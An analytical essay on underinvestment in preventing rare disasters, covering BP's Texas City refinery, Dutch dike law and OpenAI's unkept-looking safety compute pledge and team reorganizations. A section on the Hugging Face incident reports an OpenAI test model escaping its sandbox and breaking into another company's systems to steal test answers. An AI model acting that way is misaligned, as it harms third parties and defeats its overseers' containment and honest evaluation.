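Injury statistics make the problem worse because they can improve while the risk of an explosion rises. A refinery with 2,000 workers might reduce its injuries from 20 a year to 15 while neglected maintenance triples its chance of a major explosion that year, from 1% to 3%. It would still have a 97% chance of avoiding an explosion and reporting a 25% improvement in safety. Injuries are common enough that better gloves or training quickly lower the injury rate, but that rate will almost never reveal a change in the risk of an explosion until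 one happens.

BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at the Texas City refinery but had not done so because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

In 2004 BP expanded a safety programme in which staff watched one another work and pointed out hazards, and they recorded 48,000 observations that year. But the programme rarely examined equipment or management. Meanwhile, the refinery fell behind on tasks meant to prevent major accidents, completing 79% on schedule in 2004, down from 95% in 2002. The process safety manager said the rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003.

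### The capability trap

Managers can cut maintenance year after year even when the savings are smaller than the eventual cost. Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain how this happens in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, and call the process the capability trap.

1. A maintenance crew works 1,000 hours a month. It spends 600 hours repairing breakdowns and 400 on planned maintenance, which prevents later breakdowns.
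2. Under pressure to save money, managers cut the crew to 800 hours. Broken machines stop production, so the crew still spends 600 hours on repairs and halves its planned maintenance to 200.
3. Costs fall at once. Output may even rise, because the crew shuts down fewer working machines to service them. The equipment is still in good condition from earlier maintenance, so the cut looks like a success.
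4. Months or years later, neglected machines start to fail. Repairs now take 700 hours, which leaves 100 for planned maintenance, and still more machines fail.
5. Output falls and costs rise. Managers respond with more pressure to produce and to save, which reduces planned maintenance again.

To escape the trap, managers have to pay for extra maintenance while the crew is still busy with old breakdowns, so results get worse before they get better. At first, these managers have higher costs to explain. If the maintenance works, nobody gets credit for the breakdowns it prevented, while colleagues who rush to fix a broken machine have something to show for their work.

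Managers can also misjudge the cause of the trap. Repenning and Sterman (2002) argue in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* that managers often blame poor results on workers' lack of effort or discipline. When managers then apply more pressure, workers produce more for a while by skipping maintenance and training, which seems to confirm that effort was the problem.

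Texas City fits this account closely. After the cuts of the 1990s, the refinery ranked among the least reliable in the industry. Its maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, largely because of breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An industry comparison showed that Texas City was spending more on maintenance than similar refineries. Its managers mistook this for inefficiency, when part of the spending was a result of the earlier cuts, and set a goal of cutting maintenance by 25%. They responded to the accidents of 2004 mainly by enforcing work rules and punishing workers who broke them.

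The comparison with other refineries resembles the one that made Southwest's fuel hedge look expensive. But Southwest's rivals faced the same fuel prices it did, whereas an old refinery with a backlog of repairs needs more maintenance than a well-kept one.

Unlike a tail hedge, maintenance pays off in ordinary years too. If the $33 million a year that BP cut in 1999 had protected only against a $1.5 billion explosion, it would have had to lower the annual chance of one by 2.2 percentage points to break even, which is a large reduction for a rare event. But by August 2004, smaller process accidents had cost Texas City $136 million that year. BP therefore had good reason to think it was spending too little even before the explosion.

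### Wider evidence on financial pressure

An investigation of one disaster cannot show how often financial pressure harms safety, because refineries that cut their budgets and did not explode do not get comparable investigations. Two statistical studies cover many more workplaces, but their results differ.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces with their parent companies' profits. They focused on companies that met or only just beat stock analysts' forecasts, since some had probably strained to do so. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at these companies than at those that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. These companies also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which is consistent with managers pushing staff harder and cutting budgets to reach the forecast. The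 difference in injury rates was smaller where unions were stronger.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) studied what happened after regulated utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that earned their money in competitive electricity markets. She compared changes at these reactors with changes at unsold reactors over the same years. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not worsen after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

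The results may differ because Caskey and Ozel studied pressure to reach a target in a particular year, while Hausman studied a lasting change of owner. A company that has just bought a reactor expects to run it for decades and loses revenue whenever a fault shuts it down, so it can gain from maintenance that a manager trying to reach this year's forecast would postpone.

Outside supervision also differs. Federal inspectors work full time at American nuclear plants, and the industry adds its own peer reviews and mutual insurance. Refineries had far less supervision before 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted only nine planned, comprehensive process safety inspections by the federal workplace regulator in the preceding decade, none of them at a refinery. (State regulators carried out six at refineries.)

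Neither study measures the risk of a catastrophe directly. Most of the injuries Caskey and Ozel study are everyday ones, which became less common at Texas City while the danger of an explosion grew. Hausman's measures are closer to the causes of a nuclear accident, but a reactor could do well on all of them and still have a rare, serious weakness. Together the studies suggest that the profit motive does not always reduce safety, and that short-term targets are more dangerous when few outsiders are checking.

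### Leading indicators and other changes after 2005

BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the federal regulator's history, for 301 safety violations. It promised to move trailers at least 500 feet from hazardous equipment and to stop using open stacks for flammable material at its American refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with experience of refineries and process safety, and recommended that the regulator require companies to review the safety effects of mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts.

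Both investigations called for better measures of process safety, including leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, and lagging indicators, which record failures that have already happened. Lagging indicators can still be useful warnings if the failures are small and frequent, such as leaks that do not ignite. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published a standard that arranges such measures in four tiers, from large releases down to lapses in routine safety work.

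These indicators have limits. The Baker panel noted that equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date. Staff can also improve a figure without improving safety, and at Texas City they often marked tasks as complete when nobody had done them. A lack of data was only part of the problem, because the refinery already tracked unfinished safety tasks and accidental releases of material, and both had worsened for two years before the explosion. But neither figure affected bonuses in those years, and the executives who could restore the budget paid more attention to injuries.

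By April 2025, organizations had satisfactorily completed 25 of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 26 recommendations, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). That is good evidence that companies and regulators adopted the changes, but not that explosions became less likely. The board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) links the Texas City disaster to a 2022 fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries that the Baker panel had reviewed.

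Neither one fatal fire in Toledo nor several years without a fatal accident would prove whether the reforms worked. Comparing refineries that adopted the new indicators early with those that adopted them late would be more informative if it looked at leaks and smaller fires, which are common enough to count.

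## Dutch flood defence: a budget for rare disasters fixed by law

The Texas City refinery tracked its unfinished safety tasks, but tracking them did little to protect its budget. Dutch law links inspection and spending more closely by setting a standard for every main dike, requiring regular inspections, and providing a national programme and fund for the repairs. The Netherlands has kept paying for flood defence in the more than seventy years since its last catastrophic flood, although most of these rules date from 1996 or later.

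### From the 1953 flood to the Delta Act

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge broke dikes in the southwestern Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Within three weeks the government appointed a Delta Commission. Its plan became the Delta Works, a series of dams and storm surge barriers completed in 1997.

The commission also had to decide how high the dikes should be, which the mathematician David van Dantzig treated as a problem of cost. Suppose that raising a dike to height h costs I(h) and leaves a yearly flood chance of p(h), and that a flood would cost L. In simplified form, the best height minimizes

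I(h) + p(h) × L / δ,

where δ is the interest rate. The second term is the present value of all expected flood losses, so the government should keep raising the dike until the next centimetre costs more than the losses it prevents. The commission recommended that dikes in central Holland withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years.

In 2007, two years after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the government appointed a second Delta Commission, this time without a new Dutch disaster. In 2008 the commission recommended spending €1.2 billion to €1.6 billion a year until 2050, through a separate fund supplied by loans and natural gas revenues.

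The Delta Act, in force since 2012, created the fund but gave it less independence. Most of its money comes from the infrastructure ministry's own budget, according to the fund's 2025 annual report on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site.

### Standards, inspections, a commissioner and a fund

Since 2017, Dutch law has set the standard for each stretch of main dike as a yearly probability of flooding. By 2050, nobody living behind the dikes should face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Deltaprogramma (2026), the national programme's website, calls this "basic protection". Standards are stricter where a flood would kill many people or cause great economic damage.

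Most stretches have two thresholds for flood probability, a minimum standard and a warning level about three times as strict. A dike might have a warning level of 1 in 3,000 and a minimum of 1 in 1,000. Strengthening a dike takes years, so planning should start when its flood probability passes the warning level, before it reaches the minimum.

The authorities that manage the dikes must inspect them against these standards at least every twelve years. Dikes that fail the inspection can enter a national strengthening programme, which deals with the most urgent first. The national government pays half the cost. The other half comes from the water boards, regional authorities that hold elections and raise their own taxes.

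A delta commissioner proposes a national programme every year and reviews its overall direction every six years. The cabinet sends the programme to Parliament on budget day, together with the fund's budget. It must explain how it takes account of the commissioner's advice, according to a ministry memo on Officiële Bekendmakingen. An investment chief at CalPERS could end a hedge without any such public explanation.

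The fund has about €2.1 billion a year for 2026 and 2027. The 2025 budget on Officiële Bekendmakingen lists amounts through 2038, but Parliament still votes on the money every year. Staatsblad's *Wet van 8 april 2026 tot vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat* (2026) set the amount for 2026. Dutch law therefore fixes the standards and the procedure more firmly than the budget.

### Judging dikes without waiting for a flood

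Years without a flood are weak evidence that a dike is in good condition, just as years without an explosion are weak evidence that a refinery is. If neglect raised a dike's yearly chance of flooding from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the dike would still have a 98.8% chance of holding for twelve years. An inspection, however, would have a good chance of finding the problem.

In the inspection round that ended in 2011, about a third of the main dikes, roughly 1,200 kilometres, failed inspection. This gives Parliament a reason to spend money even if nobody remembers the last flood. It also lets officials show progress, because a strengthened dike can pass the test it failed before, whereas refinery maintenance rarely produces such a clear result.

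Inspection results depend on the standards and on engineers' models of how dikes fail, so the number of failing kilometres can rise even if no dike has become weaker. In the 2006 round, about a quarter of the dikes failed inspection, and inspectors reached no verdict on another third. Failures had risen by 2011 partly because inspectors knew more about the dikes.

New knowledge has also raised the expected cost. Deltaprogramma 2026, published in September 2025, estimates that the measures planned for 2015 to 2050 will cost about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion, against a budget of about €29 billion. The gap exists mainly because more dikes need strengthening than the government previously thought. The 2027 programme calls for more investment and a more intensive approach.

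### What American voters reward

Politicians may have little to gain from prevention if voters don't notice it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They combined county election results with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They then compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for changes that affected the whole country in a given election.

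Voters rewarded spending on relief after a disaster. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Government spending followed a similar pattern.

| Election | Relief per person in the preceding three years | Preparedness per person in the preceding three years |
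|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

These figures are in 2008 dollars and leave out grants to fire departments, which grew after the September 2001 attacks and mostly concerned terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. Dividing the second figure by the first gives $7.37 of avoided damage for each dollar. The benefit continues in later cycles but shrinks, because flood works wear out and future savings are worth less today. With 4% interest and 6% wear a year, which come to 17% and 26% over four years, the total is

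$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or about $15.

This estimate is imprecise. The study's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone. Even the low end exceeds the dollar spent, but Healy and Malhotra warn that the figure is an average. If the government already pays for the most urgent projects, another dollar will achieve less.

The voting result is also limited to relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Voters did not reward collective relief, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness that they received personally. They may respond to cash more than to relief itself.

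*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the conclusion that voters do not value prevention. The researchers surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and reminded them that extra spending might require higher taxes. Asked which should have priority, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Support for prevention stayed high after respondents considered arguments for relief, and it was strong again in a second survey in 2023. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others.

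Healy and Malhotra observed votes but not opinions, while Gilens and colleagues surveyed opinions and explained prevention to people who might otherwise never have thought about it. Both results could be right if voters like prevention but seldom learn which politicians paid for it. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

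The federal programme Project Impact is slight further evidence that visibility matters. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Compared with 1996, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere in the 2000 election. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, because the communities may have differed from others in other ways.

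Published dike inspections could make Dutch prevention more visible too, although ministers and water boards probably follow the results more closely than voters do.

### Cuts, delays and money moved between years

The legal protection has not kept the Delta Fund's budget intact. The national government once paid the full cost of strengthening the main dikes, but it moved half of that cost to the water boards during the spending cuts that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Dike work continued because the boards could tax people to pay for it.

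More recently, the government withheld the fund's inflation adjustment and moved some of its money to later years, according to a 2026 supplementary budget on Officiële Bekendmakingen. Withholding the adjustment reduces what the fund can buy, even if its budget in euros stays the same. If prices rose by 3% a year, a fund frozen at €2.1 billion would lose about 14% of its purchasing power in five years. Deltaprogramma's outline of the 2025 programme had already called for agreements on budget growth.

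Another apparent cut, of €260 million in flood-safety spending for 2027, was mostly a change in timing, because the government moved €225 million forward to 2026. In answers to Parliament on Officiële Bekendmakingen, it said that projects had often run late, so the ministry had deliberately planned more work than it could pay for. In 2025 the strengthening programme used its whole budget, and the fund overspent. The government did not change the budget for 2032 and later.

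In October 2026 the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, paused a series of construction projects to pay for maintenance. Dagblad010's *Karremans* (2026) reports that he expects to move more money from construction to maintenance. His letter to Parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Prioritering en perspectief Mobiliteits- en Deltafonds*, covers both the Delta Fund and the Mobility Fund, which pays for roads and railways. The attached project ranking concerns the Mobility Fund, so most of the delay may have fallen on transport projects. Unlike BP's managers, Karremans protected maintenance by delaying construction, which is more visible.

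Old structures will make these choices harder. The pumping and drainage complex at IJmuiden, which helps protect about 4 million people, is at or near the end of its technical life. Replacing it would cost €1.4 billion to €2.3 billion, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of Parliament. The whole fund spends roughly that much in a year.

In September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, told the cabinet that the country must at least double its spending on water. *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) puts current spending at just over €11 billion a year, or 1% of GDP. That total is much larger than the fund because it also covers fresh water and adaptation to extreme weather. The €9 billion gap between planned measures and budget is better evidence of a shortfall in flood defence than Verdaas's request, since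 a commissioner can be expected to ask for more money.

### Geography or legal design

Geography explains much of the system's survival. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and more than half could flood. The dikes protect most of the people who pay for them, including the residents and officials of the big cities. Most Dutch home insurance also excludes flood damage from a failure of the main dikes, so households have little other protection.

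The timing also counts against the legal explanation. The Netherlands had sustained its flood spending for more than half a century before the Delta Act created a commissioner and a fund, and some water boards are centuries old. No one can observe how much the country would have spent since 2012 without the Act.

Despite this geography, the Dutch neglected their river dikes. Residents opposed strengthening them because the work destroyed old houses and landscapes. In 1977 the government lowered the standard from a water level expected once in 3,000 years to one expected once in 1,250, but the work still fell behind. The government passed an emergency law to speed it up only after the rivers rose so high in early 1995 that about 250,000 people had to leave their homes. A separate law, in force from 1996, made standards and regular inspections mandatory for all the main dikes.

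New Orleans also lies partly below sea level. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the federal government began improving its levees and planned to finish by 1978. Healy and Malhotra report that the completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. Most of the federal taxpayers who paid for the levees lived elsewhere. This suggests that sustained spending on flood defence depends more on whether the people who pay for it also benefit than on exposure to flooding alone.

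Dutch freshwater policy provides a rough test of the legal design because it has the same commissioner, yearly programme and fund as flood defence, but no comparable standards. The 2027 programme still lists setting goals for water availability as a future task. The national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) found in *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026) that nearly three quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from 2015 to 2021 ran late. This suggests that a commissioner and a fund are not enough to keep work on schedule. The missing standards may partly explain the delays, but droughts also frighten people less than floods do, and dike projects had fallen behind schedule too before they caught up in 2025.

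## OpenAI's compute pledge and safety teams, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, promised safety research a budget of compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. It did not settle how the budget would be measured. Dutch law, by contrast, sets a measurable standard for every main dike and leaves the yearly budget to Parliament. OpenAI disbanded the team at the centre of its promise ten months after making it, and has reorganized its safety staff repeatedly since.

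### A fifth of the compute secured to date

The Superalignment team's task was to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote that nobody at the company knew how to do this yet and that such systems could arrive within the decade. They hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years, and OpenAI would give the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period.

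The team wanted so much compute because it planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and then run it on a vast scale. Chips would cost far more than salaries. A 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, put the potential value of the promised compute at more than $1 billion. That is about $10 million per year for each of the team's roughly 25 members over four years.

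A chip running a safety experiment cannot train a new product or serve a paying customer at the same time, so safety research costs the company more whenever demand for AI rises. The research also guarded against systems that did not exist, so a year without a disaster gave no evidence about whether the work was necessary.

Making the pledge benefited OpenAI immediately, while most of the cost would come later. The company used the announcement to recruit researchers, and Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool".

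### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

Six people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never gave it anything close to a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reports that the team got its compute through the company's ordinary allocation, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings.

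Executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests, according to these sources. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

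Quarterly budgets are a poor way to keep a four-year promise, because the funding has to be renewed 16 times. If a team has a 95% chance of keeping its share each time (an invented figure), it has only a 44% chance of keeping it throughout. At every budget meeting, research on future systems also competes with products that could go on sale within months. A ring-fenced budget, which managers cannot move to other uses without a special decision, would have spared the team most of this competition.

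The team also lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. In November 2023 he voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board rehired after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never returned to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after the board fight, while another said it had existed from the start.

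Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team. CalPERS's crash hedge also ended after its sponsor left, but CalPERS had never publicly promised to keep it.

### How much compute OpenAI promised

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

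The wording matters because AI companies' compute grows quickly. Suppose that OpenAI's compute in the four years after the pledge was 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, or 40 units in all. (These figures are invented.)

| Meaning of the pledge | Compute promised | Share of the four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's compute | 0.2 units | 0.5% |
| 20% of the first two years' compute | 0.8 units | 2% |
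| 20% of every year's compute | 8 units | 20% |

The most generous version of the pledge would provide 40 times as much compute as the narrowest. Even if compute only doubled each year, the narrowest version would come to 1.3% of the total. The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI already had or had arranged to get. If the company had already signed contracts for the following year's chips, the middle row of the table would apply. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which sounds like the most generous version.

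If OpenAI devoted the same amount of compute each year to the narrowest version of its pledge, it would use 5% of its compute in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. If it left everything to the fourth year, it could fulfil that version with 0.7% of that year's compute. The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken this version of the pledge.

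Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that it actually received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest group of machines, with the worst chips, so the team's share of the company's processing power may have been even lower. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

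The New Yorker's figure fits Fortune's account, but both magazines may have interviewed some of the same people. The figure is a share of all the company's compute, whereas the pledge was a share of the compute secured by July 2023. In the invented example, 1% to 2% of the first year's compute is 0.01 to 0.02 units, well below the 0.05 units of an equal yearly instalment. But if OpenAI gave alignment the same share for all four years, the total would be 0.4 to 0.8 units, two to four times the narrowest version of the pledge. The reported share is therefore good evidence that the team was short of compute while it existed, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI will miss its literal target.

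The New Yorker also reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that account is accurate, executives' belief that the pledge was unrealistic was a bigger obstacle than its vague wording, because it left them little reason to plan for keeping the pledge even under its least demanding interpretation.

### Which work counts towards the pledge

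Five U.S. senators wrote to Altman in 2024, asking whether OpenAI would honour the 20% pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety. The company replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

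The original announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI had therefore never promised all of the compute to Superalignment, although it introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence.

Counting every kind of safety work fits the announcement less well. In it, OpenAI pledged the compute to aligning superintelligent systems and described the new team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If ordinary safety testing already used 2% of OpenAI's compute each year, it would use 0.8 units over four years in the invented example. That is four times the narrowest version of the pledge, without any research on superintelligence.

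Altman added to the confusion the day after the company's reply, when he posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV. He did not mention that the pledge covered only compute already secured, as the letter to the senators had. A reader could easily conclude that a fifth of all OpenAI's compute was going to safety.

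Outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge if the company had stated the total it applied to, the amount due each year and the work that counted. Without those details, OpenAI and its critics can quote the announcement accurately and still disagree about whether the company is keeping the pledge.

### Four reorganizations

The Superalignment team's history shows why a company's spending on safety work can't be inferred from whether it has a team for that work. The team kept its name and public mission for ten months while executives refused it compute. A company can also close a team and spend more on the same work elsewhere.

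| Date | Change in organization | What is known about spending |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team | OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff; later compute unknown |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team | Unknown |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive | Unknown |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, according to a report that the company disputes | Apparently no job losses |

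The AGI Readiness team had advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person. Closing the team ended that advice but probably freed little compute, since the team did not train large models.

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

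The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut the team down at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026) summarized the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and added that nobody seemed to have lost a job, but that no single team now had an overview of all the work.

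OpenAI denied the report the next day. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

In both accounts, separate senior people are responsible for separate risks. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team, perhaps partly because "team" can mean different things. The more practical uncertainty is whether anyone below Jain still works on all the risks together, and whether the work has as many people and as much compute as before.

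### The Hugging Face incident

Weeks before the reported end of the Preparedness team, OpenAI's own models caused a serious security incident while the company was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model with its safety restrictions switched off. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the incident.

1. The model broke out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a test away from other computers.
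2. It looked for weaknesses in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.
3. It broke into those systems to steal the answers to the test.

Willison connects the test with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI model has to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which AI model was responsible. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the model was one of its own.

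OpenAI first treated the intrusion as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later saw a broader cause: its models were resorting to unintended strategies to solve hard tasks. It described the intrusion as the most severe such activity it had found in its models.

The incident was far less serious than the catastrophe Superalignment was meant to prevent, but it is useful evidence about the risk, just as vapour clouds that did not explode at Texas City were evidence that flammable material was escaping. A model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Better containment could reduce the risk of a repeat, but the model's tendency to cheat is a separate problem that could appear in other settings.

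### Calm periods do not explain the timing

Competition for chips and the loss of Sutskever are more convincing explanations for what happened to the Superalignment team than growing confidence after a calm period. The team lasted only ten months, and at least some of its compute problems apparently began at the start, which left little time for such confidence to grow.

The July 2026 merger is harder to interpret because OpenAI's executives may not have known about the intrusion when they decided on the merger. Wired reported it on 10 July, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The reported end of the Preparedness team came about ten days after OpenAI's public admission, so a lack of recent warnings can hardly explain why executives divided the team's work at that moment.

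This argument has limits. Executives could have planned the change as part of the merger, before they learned of the intrusion. They could also have taken the incident as proof that the company can survive such failures, as managers at Texas City may have done after earlier vapour clouds. And if OpenAI's denial is right, there was no closure to explain.

Heidecke's departure is a better explanation for the timing. His responsibilities had included testing models for dangerous capabilities, and new leaders often rearrange the work they inherit. Constantin reports that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before an initial public offering, which is another possible motive. A company preparing to go public has reason to simplify its structure and cut costs. But moving people between teams saves little money if they all keep their jobs, so the streamlining is not good evidence of a cut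 in safety spending.

### The August pause and the postponed share offering

In early August OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, and delayed its wider release. Astra was much better at cybersecurity tasks than earlier models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), it might be able to find and exploit, without human help, software flaws that the software's makers don't know about. OpenAI wanted stricter controls on how it developed and tested such models.

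On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what protection they require. The new measures covered the security of research environments, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning and more alignment research.

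Press reports put different weight on these reasons. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) links the pause to the intrusion in its headline, while Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) also cites the growing cyber capabilities of advanced models.

Whether OpenAI was responding to a test result or to an incident helps predict what it will do in calmer times. A company that tightens safeguards only after an embarrassing incident behaves like the homeowners who bought flood insurance after a flood and later let it lapse, while one that stops when a test crosses a set threshold can act before any harm occurs, as Dutch authorities do when a dike passes its warning level. The pause was at least partly a response to a test result, since the evidence about Astra came from OpenAI's assessment of what the model could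 do. But OpenAI decided within weeks of the intrusion, when a worrying result would have been unusually hard to ignore.

Delay counts as safety spending too, because a company gives up revenue and some of its lead over competitors while it waits. The pause is therefore better evidence that safety spending rose than any of the team changes are that it fell, although its cost is unknown and it affected only some of OpenAI's work. On 1 September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon, but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's strongest cyber tools. This restriction may reduce OpenAI's sales for longer than the pause did.

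Later that month OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) links the decision to safety, and notes that Altman had backed a call by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models. If the companies slowed down together, spending on safety would put each at less of a disadvantage, just as an airline's fuel hedge looks less expensive when its rivals are paying for one too.

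Postponing the offering does not give safety researchers any compute. It may spare the company some pressure from new shareholders to raise revenue and cut costs, at least for a while. It could also make money harder to raise, which might tighten every budget. Companies often have several reasons for delaying a share sale, so Altman's explanation is only moderate evidence that safety was the deciding reason.

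Employees are another source of pressure, and losing them is expensive. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes sought-after researchers pushing executives towards stronger safety measures when some pay packages in the industry had reached hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2023 the compute pledge helped OpenAI keep such people. By May 2024, besides Sutskever and Leike, at least six safety researchers from various teams had left within a few months.

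### Integrated or separate safety teams

After Leike's resignation in 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended connecting safety more closely with the rest of research. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn describes this as a shift from theoretical work on future systems to testing the models OpenAI was developing.

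Having safety researchers work alongside the people training a model has real advantages. The researchers can find problems early, when they are easier to fix, and test their ideas on the newest systems. Their colleagues also find it harder to treat safety as somebody else's job. A separate team may produce excellent research that the people building the next model never use.

Making safety work part of model training might also protect its budget. CalPERS's hedge was easy to criticize because its losses appeared on their own line, while the cost of other ways to reduce risk was harder to see. Likewise, executives looking for spare chips can easily identify a separate safety team's allocation. Safety tests that are part of training a model are harder to remove, especially if the company cannot sell the model without them.

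But safety spending is hard to defend when people can't easily track it. When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, journalists and senators noticed and asked about its compute. If a combined research and safety department moved a tenth of its safety compute to product work, outsiders would probably never find out, and some of its own staff might not either.

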